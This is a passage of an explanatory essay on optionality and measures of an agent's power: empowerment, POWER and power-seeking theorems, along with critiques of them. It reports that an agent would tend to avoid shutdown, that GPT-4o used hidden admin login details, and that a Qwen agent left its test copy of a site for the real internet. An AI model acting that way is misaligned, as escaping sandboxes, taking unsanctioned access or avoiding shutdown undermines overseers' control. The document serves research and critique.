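Few managers say they value real options formally. Saadi, Baker and Dutta (2011), in *Management views on real options in capital budgeting*, surveyed Canadian firms and found that 36 of 214, or 16.8%, used real options, which came last among nine techniques. Managers mostly blamed a lack of expertise. In a survey reported by the magazine CFO, 11.4% of respondents used the method, against 96% for net present value. The magazine also cited a 2001 handbook's prediction that real options would replace net present value within ten years.

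These surveys show what managers calculate, but managers might still invest as the theory recommends without using its formulas. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* finds that Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity were consistent with option theory but not with the plain net-present-value rule. Copper is a favourable case for the theory because it has a public price that a single mine can do little to change. *Presidential Address*, which draws on surveys of finance chiefs, finds that companies rely on simple rules that they seldom change, and regard their own forecasts as reliable only two years ahead. Such companies would struggle to estimate a project's volatility over decades, but they could still use a rule of thumb of the kind Kogut and Kulatilaka had in mind, such as demanding a wide margin over cost before investing.

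### Optionality as a general strategy

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb has made the broadest popular case for collecting options. Taleb (2012), in *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, argues that convex payoffs, rather than luck or planned research, account for the progress of technology. A payoff is convex when a favourable surprise brings more than an unfavourable surprise of the same size takes away. A call option has a convex payoff, and so does an experiment that brings a small loss if it fails and a large gain if it works. Farnam Street's *Seven Rules of Anti-Fragility* lists the advice he draws from this, including that convexity is easier to attain than knowledge and that one should almost always split one's stake equally among many such bets.

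An inventor can profit on average without knowing which experiments will work, but she still needs to know roughly how good the odds are compared with the price. If an experiment costs 1 and has a one-in-five chance of returning 10, she gains 1 on average. If the chance of the same payoff is one in twenty, she loses 0.5 on average. Buyers of traded options can also pay too much. The blog Falkenblog objects to Taleb that financial options have long had poor average returns, especially those that pay only after a large price move. Moontower Meta's *The Options Cage* quotes a related argument that, because every buyer of an option needs a seller, buyers will tend to overpay if people are too keen to own options.

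The argument about sellers is strong for contracts but weaker for options in general. Nobody has to sell the government the right to leave a river alone, and an inventor who finds a cheap experiment takes nothing from anyone. Ruin is a more serious problem for Taleb's strategy, because a payoff is one-sided only while something limits the loss. Taleb acknowledges that trial and error can't work unconditionally, since errors make planes crash and buildings collapse. If each trial has a one-in-twenty chance of ending the series, an inventor has about a 36% chance of completing twenty trials.

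In KSJD's *Latest College Graduates Enter A More Optimistic Economy* (2017), Harvard Business School professor Mihir Desai criticises students who talk of "maximizing optionality" and take prestigious jobs and degrees because these keep many careers open. He argues that options are supposed to let people take large risks, but that these students get so used to acquiring them that they never act on any larger ambition, and some are still in the same place twenty years later.

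Desai relies on what he has seen among graduates of elite universities, and some of those who stayed may have liked their jobs. A prestigious job also pays a salary, so its holder benefits even if she never moves to one of the careers it keeps open. But his complaint is consistent with option theory, because a firm can use the formula for V* to decide when to stop waiting as well as when to wait. Someone who would turn down every risky venture, however good it became, gains nothing from being free to choose one. Taleb's inventor avoids this mistake by exercising her option whenever an experiment works.

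## Can the openness of an agent's future be measured without naming a goal?

Every value we have calculated so far depended on a payoff that somebody wanted, such as the profit from a dam or a diner's favourite dish. If nobody knows an agent's goals, we need a measure that uses only what the agent can do. The simplest is the number of states the agent can reach, counted as we did at the fork.

Counting can mislead, though, because the total depends on the horizon and on how finely someone divides the world into states, as the fork showed. A count also leaves out probability. Suppose the doors at the junction are faulty, so that each leads to its own room 80% of the time and to each of the other two 10% of the time. The agent can still end up in any of the three rooms, but it has less control over which. If every door led to a random room, the count would still be three, even though the agent's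 choice of door would make no difference.

### From counting to bits

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure that takes chance into account. It treats the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line, with the agent's actions at one end and its senses at the other. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, the most information, in bits, that the actions can carry to what the agent senses later.

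To calculate it, we fix a horizon of n steps and list every possible sequence of n actions. For each sequence, we work out how likely the agent is to sense each possible state at the end. We then imagine that the agent picks a sequence at random, and ask how much someone who saw only the final state would learn about which sequence it picked. This amount is the mutual information between the action sequence A and the sensed state S:

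I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, their entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. H(S) is the uncertainty about the final state before we know the actions, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that H(S) is high when the agent can reach varied outcomes, and H(S | A) is low when its actions have predictable results. The agent's empowerment is the largest value I(A; S) can take as we vary the probabilities of the action sequences, so it depends on what the agent could do and not on its habits.

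In a world without chance, the actions determine the final state, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. The corridor, with one reachable state, therefore has 0 bits of empowerment. The junction has three reachable states and 1.58 bits, and the fork has four states and 2 bits at a horizon of two steps. Each doubling of the number of states adds one bit, so the second state adds much more than the thousandth. In an open grid, empowerment therefore grows slowly as the horizon lengthens, but it jumps when an object the agent can move comes within range.

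Noise lowers empowerment. With the faulty doors, H(S) is still 1.58 bits, but 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain after the agent has chosen a door, so its empowerment is 0.66 bits. That is less than the 1 bit it would have with only two reliable doors. If every door leads to a random room, its empowerment is zero. Other agents can also be a source of noise. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* finds that an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour is hard to predict, so an agent seeking empowerment will avoid collisions with others.

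Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that empowerment measures an agent's ability to sense its control as well as the control itself. If a junction leads to three rooms that differ only in their wallpaper, and the agent can't see wallpaper, it senses the rooms as a single state and has no empowerment at the junction. This removes one arbitrary choice, since which states count as different now depends on the agent's senses. But it leaves out effects that the agent never perceives. A woman who gives money to a distant village and never hears what became of it may have changed many lives, but that adds nothing to her empowerment.

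### Balancing a pole without being told to

In a standard control theory exercise, a controller has to keep a pole hinged to a cart upright by pushing the cart left or right. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, simulated this system without giving the controller that task. They proposed empowerment as a general version of mobility, the number of moves a player has in a board game.

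The controller could push with a force of 10 newtons in either direction, so there were 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes. After each sequence, it sensed only the pole's angle, which the researchers sorted into 101 bins. They used the physics of the cart to calculate each position's empowerment over the next ten steps. At every step, the controller chose the push that would lead to the position with more empowerment.

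This was enough to balance the pole, even though the controller looked only eleven steps ahead and had no overall plan for keeping it up. When the pole is nearly upright, different pushes can lead to many different angles. Once a motionless pole leans beyond a critical angle, it falls whatever the controller does, so empowerment drops to zero.

A pole that leaned to one side while swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one, but the controller couldn't get the pole into such a position with its own pushes. The method also relied on an accurate model of the cart, and the researchers had decided that the controller would sense only the pole's angle. If it had sensed only the cart's position, the angle would probably have mattered much less. The researchers didn't give the controller a goal, but their choice of sensor partly determined its behaviour,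 as a goal would have.

### Having control and using it

The controller kept the pole in a position from which many other angles were reachable, but it didn't move the pole to any of them. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes having control from using it. Potential empowerment is the most information that an agent's behaviour could carry into its future from a given state. Effective empowerment is the amount that its actual behaviour carries. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there has high potential empowerment, because many trails lead down. Hikers who take different trails down have effective empowerment too. Similarly, an agent that always takes door A at the junction has 1.58 bits of potential empowerment but no effective empowerment.

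Ji and colleagues also let the agent choose among skills, which are ways of behaving that can respond to events along the way, whereas the original definition by Klyubin and colleagues had it fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. In the new version, the horizon is random and tends to be longer when the discount factor is closer to 1.

Earlier researchers had noticed that highly empowered states tend to be central, in the sense that many other states are easy to reach from them. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this. Each way of behaving gives a probability distribution over the states where the agent may later be. If we treat these distributions as points in a space, we can look for the centre that is as close as possible to the farthest of them. The distance from this centre to the farthest point is the potential empowerment:

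E(s) = min_q max_p D(p ‖ q)

Here p ranges over the distributions that the agent can bring about from state s, q is a candidate for the centre, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. At the junction, each reliable door leads to one room with certainty, while the centre gives each room a probability of 1/3. Each door's distribution therefore has a divergence of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, from the centre, as before. The most central state is the one with the largest such divergence, wherever it lies on the map.

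In one small grid world, a key at the top of a hallway gave access to areas that were otherwise closed. An agent seeking potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room. In another grid world, a narrow doorway joined two halves of a room. With a discount factor of 0.5, empowerment was high at the doorway and in the middle of each half. With a discount factor of 0.95, it was highest at the doorway, where the agent has to commit to one side or the other to get anywhere quickly.

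The theorem extends to worlds where states vary continuously, but the problem of dividing the world into states returns there. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can have unlimited empowerment over futures that all lie within a tiny region, as long as its skills lead to distinguishable results. For example, someone who can set a dial to any of 1,000 distinguishable positions within a millimetre has about 10 bits of empowerment, while someone who can choose among three careers has about 1.58 bits.

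### Larger worlds

Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical in a large world, because it requires finding the best set of skills for every state. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate it by training two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The skill policy learns many ways of behaving. They also train a neural network to identify each skill from where it started and where it led. If the network succeeds, the skills must lead to distinct futures, so the starting state has high empowerment. The seeking policy then learns to reach states with high estimated empowerment.

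The researchers tried this in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Without any reward from the game, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements in each run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier result for exploration without rewards with the same amount of training. The agent also avoided and killed zombies, and early in training it learned to build a shelter from plants and crafting tables. Agents rewarded only for surviving did not learn the more complex crafting.

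Ji and colleagues describe the seeking policy as accruing power and the skills as spending it. In Crafter, for example, the agent gathers wood and then uses it to make a tool. Spending power this way resembles exercising an option.

The agents' behaviour depended heavily on which parts of the world the researchers included in the calculation. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" shared an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables, including the ant's joints, the seeking policy moved it to the middle of the arena. When it covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In Crafter, the researchers counted only the agent's inventory because they didn't want it to gain empowerment from controlling its own health and hunger, for instance through a skill that made it less healthy. An agent scored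 on its inventory has an obvious reason to collect things, so its gathering is weak evidence that empowerment leads to gathering in general. The shelter is somewhat better evidence of unplanned behaviour, because a finished shelter isn't part of the inventory.

### Forces that favour many paths

An earlier proposal from physics measures the variety of whole paths instead of the information that actions carry. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, imagined a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied possible futures. They defined the entropy of the paths that start from state X and last for a time τ as

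S(X, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X),

where k is a constant and the sum becomes an integral when paths vary continuously. The force is

F = T ∇S(X, τ),

so it points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, with a strength set by T.

In their simulations, this force pushed a particle to the centre of a box. When applied to a cart, the force swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there. They also built puzzles modelled on animal intelligence tests. In one, a large disc knocked a smaller disc into a narrow tube, which freed a third disc that the large one couldn't reach. In another, two discs pulled together on a string to bring an object within reach.

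Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula can't explain the simpler results. If time moves in steps and the random jolts are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same path entropy wherever the system is. A walker who flips a fair coin to decide each step has 1,024 equally likely ten-step paths from any starting point, so no direction leads to greater variety and the force is zero. Walls that ended some of the paths could change this, but the walls in the simulations were elastic. If time is continuous, the path entropy is infinite. Comparing the system with a reference process could repair the formula, but Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified one. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles.

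Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis complained in the New Yorker that the theory's physics was "made up", according to the science writer Philip Ball in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013). Ball replied that physicists often explore invented laws to see what would follow from them, but he found a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up over the top. Kappen's objection is more serious for the theory, because even an invented law has to produce the behaviour its inventors attribute to it.

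Even with a sound formula, path entropy would be a doubtful measure of power, because the walker's paths vary with the coin toss, which the walker doesn't control.

### Acting in as many ways as possible

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, also use the entropy of paths, but they let the agent choose how varied its own actions will be. Their maximum occupancy principle, developed in Rubén Moreno-Bote's group, holds that agents act to maximise

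V(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ))].

E is the average over possible futures, and γ is the discount factor. H(A | sₜ) measures how varied the agent's actions are in its current state, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) measures how unpredictable the next state is after an action. α and β weight these two terms. A dead agent can do only one thing forever, so its future adds nothing to V. An agent following the principle therefore eats and avoids danger to keep moving, even though it gets no reward for either.

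Empowerment subtracts the unpredictability of outcomes, while occupancy adds it whenever β is above zero. The table shows both measures for different versions of the junction, with α and β equal to 1.

| Doors at the junction | Possible endings | Empowerment (bits) | Occupancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reliable doors | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three reliable doors | 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Three doors that work 80% of the time | 3 | 0.66 | 2.51 |
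| Three doors that lead to random rooms | 3 | 0 | 3.17 |
| Four reliable doors, two of them to the same room | 3 | 1.58 | 2 |

The random doors have the lowest empowerment and the highest occupancy. Setting β to zero would stop randomness from raising occupancy, but a second door to the same room would still raise it, because the formula counts actions separately even when they have the same result. Both features make occupancy a poor measure of control. They matter less for explaining why animals behave in such varied ways, which was Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' purpose.

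In one simulation, an agent lived in a world of four rooms, each with a source of food. The occupancy agent explored all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy was low, while an agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one source. On the cart, the occupancy agent kept swinging the pole from side to side, while an empowerment-seeking agent held it nearly upright. In the four-room world, the empowerment-seeking agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. It looked only three steps ahead on the cart and five in the rooms, so a longer horizon might have changed its behaviour. But the contrast resembles the one between potential and effective empowerment, since the occupancy agent keeps using its freedom while the other stays where it has plenty of freedom.

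The researchers also made one room noisy, so that moves there had random results. A higher β drew the occupancy agent into this room, while a higher discount factor kept it away, because a patient agent gives more weight to the risk of not reaching food later. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't observe their whole situation. These agents switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs about the world.

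### Measuring language-model agents

A language model agent may browse websites or use software through text, and its states are hard to count because the same situation can be worded in many ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment from records of what such agents did and saw. A neural network converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The method then estimates how much an agent's action helps to predict what it will see later. In a small grid world with reworded descriptions, the method's typical error was about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that treated every wording as a separate state.

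They also tested whether the estimate could be used to detect when an agent gains access to something. They put the login details for a shop's administration site on a hidden page, and OpenAI's GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative figure comes from the approximation. The calculation used no information about which actions were logins, so a similar method might help people notice when an agent gains access that nobody thought to monitor.

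On a set of web-browsing tests, agents with higher estimated empowerment generally did better in three of the four areas, though the researchers compared only four models there, all now outdated. In one exception, a model called Qwen often left the test's copy of Reddit for the real internet. The variety of pages it reached raised its estimated empowerment, although it was failing its tasks. In another, a customer-service test where all the models did badly, the smaller ones invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages. This counts as influence under the definition of empowerment, because what they typed affected what they saw next.

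## Does reaching more states mean achieving more goals?

An agent that can trigger many different error messages has some influence over what happens to it, but hardly anyone would want that kind of influence. Empowerment still counts it, because the measure doesn't depend on what an agent might want. POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues proposed, takes goals into account by averaging, over many possible goals, the reward an agent could get from its present state.

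### Calculating POWER

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent collects a reward at every step, depending on the state it is in. An agent that stays in an end state therefore collects the same reward again and again. If V(s) is the attainable value of state s, R(s) is the reward for being there and γ is the discount factor, then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the possible reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can do nothing about it. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average per step. Without this, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

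An agent in the corridor will spend every later step in L. Its discounted total reward over those steps is γ/(1 − γ) times the reward for L, so the factors cancel and POWER is the average reward for L. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER equals the averages found earlier for the fork: 1/2 in the corridor, 3/4 at the junction, and n/(n + 1) with n end states one step away.

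The fork is two steps from every ending, so its POWER depends on the agent's patience. A very impatient agent cares only about the next state, and the better of the corridor and the junction is worth 2/3 on average. For a very patient agent, only the ending matters, and the best of four endings is worth 4/5 on average.

| End states one step away | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
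| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.63 |

Going from 1,000 end states to 2,000 raises empowerment by one bit, as much as going from one to two. It raises POWER by only about 0.0005, because an agent with 1,000 end states to choose from can already find one that is nearly perfect.

The gains shrink more slowly, though, when few endings would satisfy the agent's goals. Suppose each ending has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. With n endings, POWER is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A second ending adds almost as much as the first, and going from 100 endings to 200 still raises POWER from 0.63 to 0.87.

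### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues give two kinds of case in which empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues first defined it, misjudges an agent's control. One arises from the fixed horizon. For example, an agent in a hall might be able to step into either of two side rooms but have to return on the next step. At any odd horizon it could be in either room, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. At any even horizon it must be back in the hall, so it has none. Its empowerment keeps alternating between these values as the horizon lengthens, whereas its POWER converges to 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient, because it spends half its time in the better room, worth 2/3 on average, and half in the hall, worth 1/2.

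The other problem is that empowerment depends only on where the agent can end up. Suppose a tourist will spend today in one of two seaside towns and tomorrow in one of two mountain towns. If trains connect every seaside town to every mountain town, she can pick her favourite of each. If each seaside town has a train to only one mountain town, a different one for each, choosing today's town also fixes tomorrow's. She can reach two towns today and two tomorrow in either case, so her empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But if each town has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, her best trip has an average total reward of 1.33 with all the trains and 1.23 with one train from each seaside town.

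Changing the definition of empowerment can solve both problems. Ji and colleagues use a random horizon, which avoids the jumps between odd and even steps. Turner and colleagues themselves suggest measuring information about the agent's whole path. The tourist would then have 2 bits of empowerment with all the trains and 1 bit with only some.

Even after these repairs, empowerment and POWER can rank junctions differently when doors are unreliable. With the three faulty doors, which work 80% of the time, the junction has 0.66 bits of empowerment, less than the 1 bit it would have with two reliable doors. But its POWER is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.675, slightly more than the 0.667 it would have with two reliable doors. POWER is higher because the agent usually gets the best of three rooms instead of the best of two, and even the wrong room is worth something. Noise reduces empowerment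 by making results harder to trace back to actions, but it reduces POWER only by making results worse.

### Why most goals favour the side with more endings

POWER depends on which goals we average over and how much weight each gets. Turner and colleagues rearranged rewards to get a result that holds whatever goals we start with.

Suppose L is worth 0.9, A 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, so the agent should go left at the fork. If we swap the rewards for L and A, it should go right. The same swap turns every goal that favours the left path into a goal that favours the right path, and it never turns two different goals into the same one. So for any set of rewards, at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left. These four numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, of which 18 favour right and 6 favour left. (If the corridor and junction carry rewards too, we swap those as well.)

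This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they claim that keeping options open is optimal for "most" goals. They count each arrangement once, and acknowledge that some arrangements may be much more likely than others in practice. The same pairing works for POWER. For any distribution of goals, at least as many of its rearrangements give the junction more POWER than the corridor as give the corridor more.

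The argument needs a symmetry in which relabelling states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right, with the same timing and probabilities. The shortcut to L breaks this symmetry, because no ending on the right is one step away. If only the endings carry rewards, and those rewards are independent and uniform, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 should go left for 5/8 of possible goals, even though three of the four endings are on the right.

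For an agent that cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, the delay makes no difference, so a looser symmetry is enough. Only the places where the agent can settle matter, and each is either a single state or a repeating loop of states. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of these places contains a copy of a smaller set, the larger set is the better one to reach for most goals. So for most goals, it is better to avoid any particular dead end when there are several other places to settle. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost on the left is about to catch the player. Moving left leads to a single "game over" state, while moving right leaves thousands of possible futures. Moving right is better under most ways of assigning rewards to states, although few of them resemble the game's actual score. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would tend to avoid being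 shut down.

This result concerns where an agent ends up, not how it gets there, and the route through the states with most POWER can be a detour. The theorems also assume an optimal agent. When the rewards for L and A are swapped, an optimal agent changes its path, but an agent acting from habit might go left both times, and the pairing would fail. The number of states must be finite, so that the set of rearrangements to compare is definite, and the agent must know which state it is in. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they do not claim to have proved that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

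### When information about the future brings reward

POWER is defined so that it rises with the number of good endings. Whether empowerment also helps an agent achieve goals is a separate question, which Ji and colleagues study in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They imagine an agent that learns a set of skills before it knows its task. It then finds out the reward for each state and uses the skill with the highest average reward.

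For worlds with a finite number of states, they prove that empowerment guarantees some benefit. They draw each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with an average of zero, and in the simplest case set its variance equal to the number of states. This means that splitting one state into two doesn't change how much an agent can expect to gain. If the skills carry I units of information about the future, the best skill brings an average reward J of at least

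J ≥ I/(c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8.

The formula uses natural logarithms, and its guarantee works out to about 0.34 of reward per bit. With three reliable doors, counting only the rooms behind them, the guaranteed reward is 0.54, while the agent gets 1.47 on average. With a hundred doors, the guaranteed reward is 2.3 and the agent gets about 25. The guarantee still holds as options multiply, but it falls further below the reward the agent gets. Ji and colleagues find that it is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

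An agent can't use a minimum of this kind to decide which of two positions is better. Ji and colleagues construct a pair of positions, much like our two reliable doors and three faulty ones, in which the one with more empowerment is worse for adapting to a new task.

The guarantee also needs goals that treat all states alike. If every goal assigns the same reward to all hundred rooms, the choice of room carries 6.6 bits but has no effect on the reward. Ji and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of skills, even when rewards vary widely in ways the skills can't affect.

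When states vary continuously, the link between reaching more states and achieving more goals can disappear. Suppose the reward changes by at most 1 per metre of movement. On the one-millimetre dial, no setting can then be worth more than 0.001 above any other. Increasing the number of distinguishable positions from 1,000 to a million would double a person's empowerment to about 20 bits, and adding more would increase it without limit, but she still couldn't gain more than 0.001. This depends on the reward changing smoothly, so it may not hold for the dial of a safe, where a millimetre can determine whether the door opens.

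### From influence to attained goals

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) connects empowerment to a direct measure of success. In its setting, a robot assists a person who has one of N possible goals, but the robot doesn't know which. The person's individual power is a score that combines how likely she would be to attain each goal if she pursued it.

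The link is a quantity they call goal revelation, the amount an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. If she usually gets what she pursues, and no outcome satisfies two goals, the observer can usually infer her goal from the outcome. High individual power therefore guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation. In the simplest version of their measure, if she fails a fraction e of the time on average, the guaranteed minimum is

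B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If she does no better than chance, B is zero. Goal revelation also has an upper limit. Her goal can affect the world only through her actions, so outcomes can't reveal more about her goal than her actions carry into the future. That amount in turn can't exceed her empowerment, which is the most that any behaviour could carry. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues thus prove that

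B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by her actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

At the junction with faulty doors, if each room is one person's possible goal, e is 0.2 and all four quantities equal 0.66 bits. In general they can differ widely, as two examples show.

Suppose a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven unrelated switches. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so she has 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the switches but lets her attain any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would act like the first, and she would never attain any goal. Adding switches or steps could make the difference in empowerment as large as we like.

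In the other example, the person has two possible goals and attains whichever she pursues 90% of the time. The rest of the time she gets a result that reveals nothing about her goal, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the controls are rewired so that pursuing either goal produces the other one, an observer who knows about the wiring can still infer her goal, and goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But she never attains her goal, and the guaranteed minimum B falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

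The rewiring harms her only if she keeps pressing the same button. If she noticed, she could press the other one. POWER would therefore be the same for both lifts, because it is calculated for an agent who already uses the controls as well as possible.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where a person had eight actions and could want any of five outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the guaranteed minimum 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same state as best in 57.8% of environments. Random rankings would agree only 2% of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the result to a coin flip. The state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. So empowerment was a fairly good guide here, but these environments suited it because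 every outcome was something the person might want and no controls were mislabelled.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Even if having more options would help an agent achieve most goals it might have, the agent may not pursue those options. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that people often assume without argument that an agent will pursue what would help it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorems allow for this in principle, since a reward function can penalise robbery. But whether an agent robs the bank then depends on its reward function, and we can't learn which one it has by counting reward functions.

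Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would favour something other than helping, but nobody concludes from this that a reasonably decent person is likely to harm her. Similarly, an agent at the fork chooses a path based on its own rewards, regardless of how they might have been arranged. Counting the arrangements is useful only for predicting an agent's behaviour, and only when there is reason to think they are about equally likely. Thorstad argues that treating them as equally likely ignores the fact that designers will try to give artificial agents suitable goals.

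Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. Neither point provides the missing probabilities. How likely designers are to fail depends on how people train machines, and can't be derived from the theorems.

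Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. Suppose we add a third path at the fork, leading to a junction with 96 rooms where the agent can do nothing but count sheep. If every ending is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it should take this path for 96% of possible goals. Thorstad calls his version Dreamland and argues that it presents a dilemma. If a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting rooms as much the same, we can't predict its behaviour by counting states, so we can't argue that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one state. If the agent would go to Dreamland, designers could make dangerous agents harmless by building one.

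More plausibly, the rooms are much the same. A defender of the theorems can reply that being switched off differs from being active in ways that matter for many goals, so the argument about shutdown may still hold if the states are described better. But this reply relies on a judgement about what agents are likely to want, and counting states was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

Gallow finds that a rational agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance and towards acts that give it more choices later. As an example of the first bias, tossing a coin to decide between A and B is never better than choosing the one you prefer. Thorstad draws on this work to question whether an agent that wanted to keep its options open would disempower humanity, since doing so might leave it with fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad also points out that an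 agent biased towards keeping its options open need not try to maximize the chance that they last.

Tarsney defends part of the inference by making it more precise. He describes a position by the lotteries it offers, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. He assumes that we know nothing about an agent's goals except that it doesn't value every outcome equally, so any rearrangement of its preferences is as likely as any other. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger position. If the larger position also leaves room to improve on every lottery in the smaller one, whatever the agent wants, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger one.

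Most real choices involve giving something up, so Tarsney also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. In these comparisons, having more options can make no difference to how likely an agent is to choose a position. Suppose one raffle offers a 1/2 chance of a bicycle, a 1/3 chance of a radio and a 1/6 chance of a book. A rival organiser offers a choice of two raffles. The first is a relabelled copy of the original, with the chances of the bicycle and the radio swapped. The second is an extra option, with a 1/6 chance of the bicycle, 2/3 of the radio and 1/6 of the book. People who prefer the bicycle to the radio will choose the original raffle and people who prefer the radio will choose the rival, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to choose either. The extra raffle is useful only to people who would have chosen the rival anyway.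 Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose the position with the relabelled copy if that position also leaves room for improvement in every direction.

No such comparison can rank every pair of positions, as his two levers showed. Agents that are easy to please prefer the lever that rules out one of the four endings, while agents that are hard to please prefer the lever that makes one ending likelier. If rewards are independent and uniform, both levers are worth exactly 0.6 on average, so they confer equal POWER. Empowerment is 0.42 bits for the lever that rules out an ending and 0.21 bits for the other. We can't predict from either measure which lever an agent will pull unless we know more about its goals.

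These difficulties shrink as an agent's power becomes more complete. If an agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, it could do at least as well by its own standards as in any other position, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore thinks that reasoning from an agent's options to its behaviour is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It is much less informative about an agent in a world like the present one, where many others hold power, seeking more of it is risky, and success may mean giving up a quiet private life.

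## Is being able to go back the same as having many ways forward?

At the fork, every step closes something off for good, but most everyday moves can be undone. A person who walks into the kitchen can walk out again. Reversibility means being able to return to an earlier state after leaving it. An agent can have either reversibility or many options without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

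A prisoner who can walk between two cells and a hotel guest who can walk between ten rooms can both undo every move, but the guest has more places to go. If each cell or room has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, a very patient agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the cells and 10/11 in the hotel.

Irreversible steps also differ in whether they leave a person with more or fewer options. Someone who breaks a vase loses every future in which the vase is whole and gains nothing in return. Learning to read can't be undone either, but it gives a person far more to choose from. Similarly, someone who leaves a small room by a door that locks behind her can't go back in, but she may now be able to reach a whole town.

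Over an unlimited horizon, learning to read adds no reachable states, because whatever a person can do afterwards, she could already do before, by learning to read first. It only brings those states closer. Walking from the fork to the junction also brings states closer without adding any. For a very impatient agent, this raises POWER from 2/3 to 3/4, because three endings are now one step away. For a very patient agent, it lowers POWER from 4/5 to 3/4, because L is no longer reachable. So whether an irreversible step raises or lowers POWER can depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Luck and other people can add states that an agent couldn't have reached alone, as when a guard unlocks a cell.

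### What a reversible step can cost

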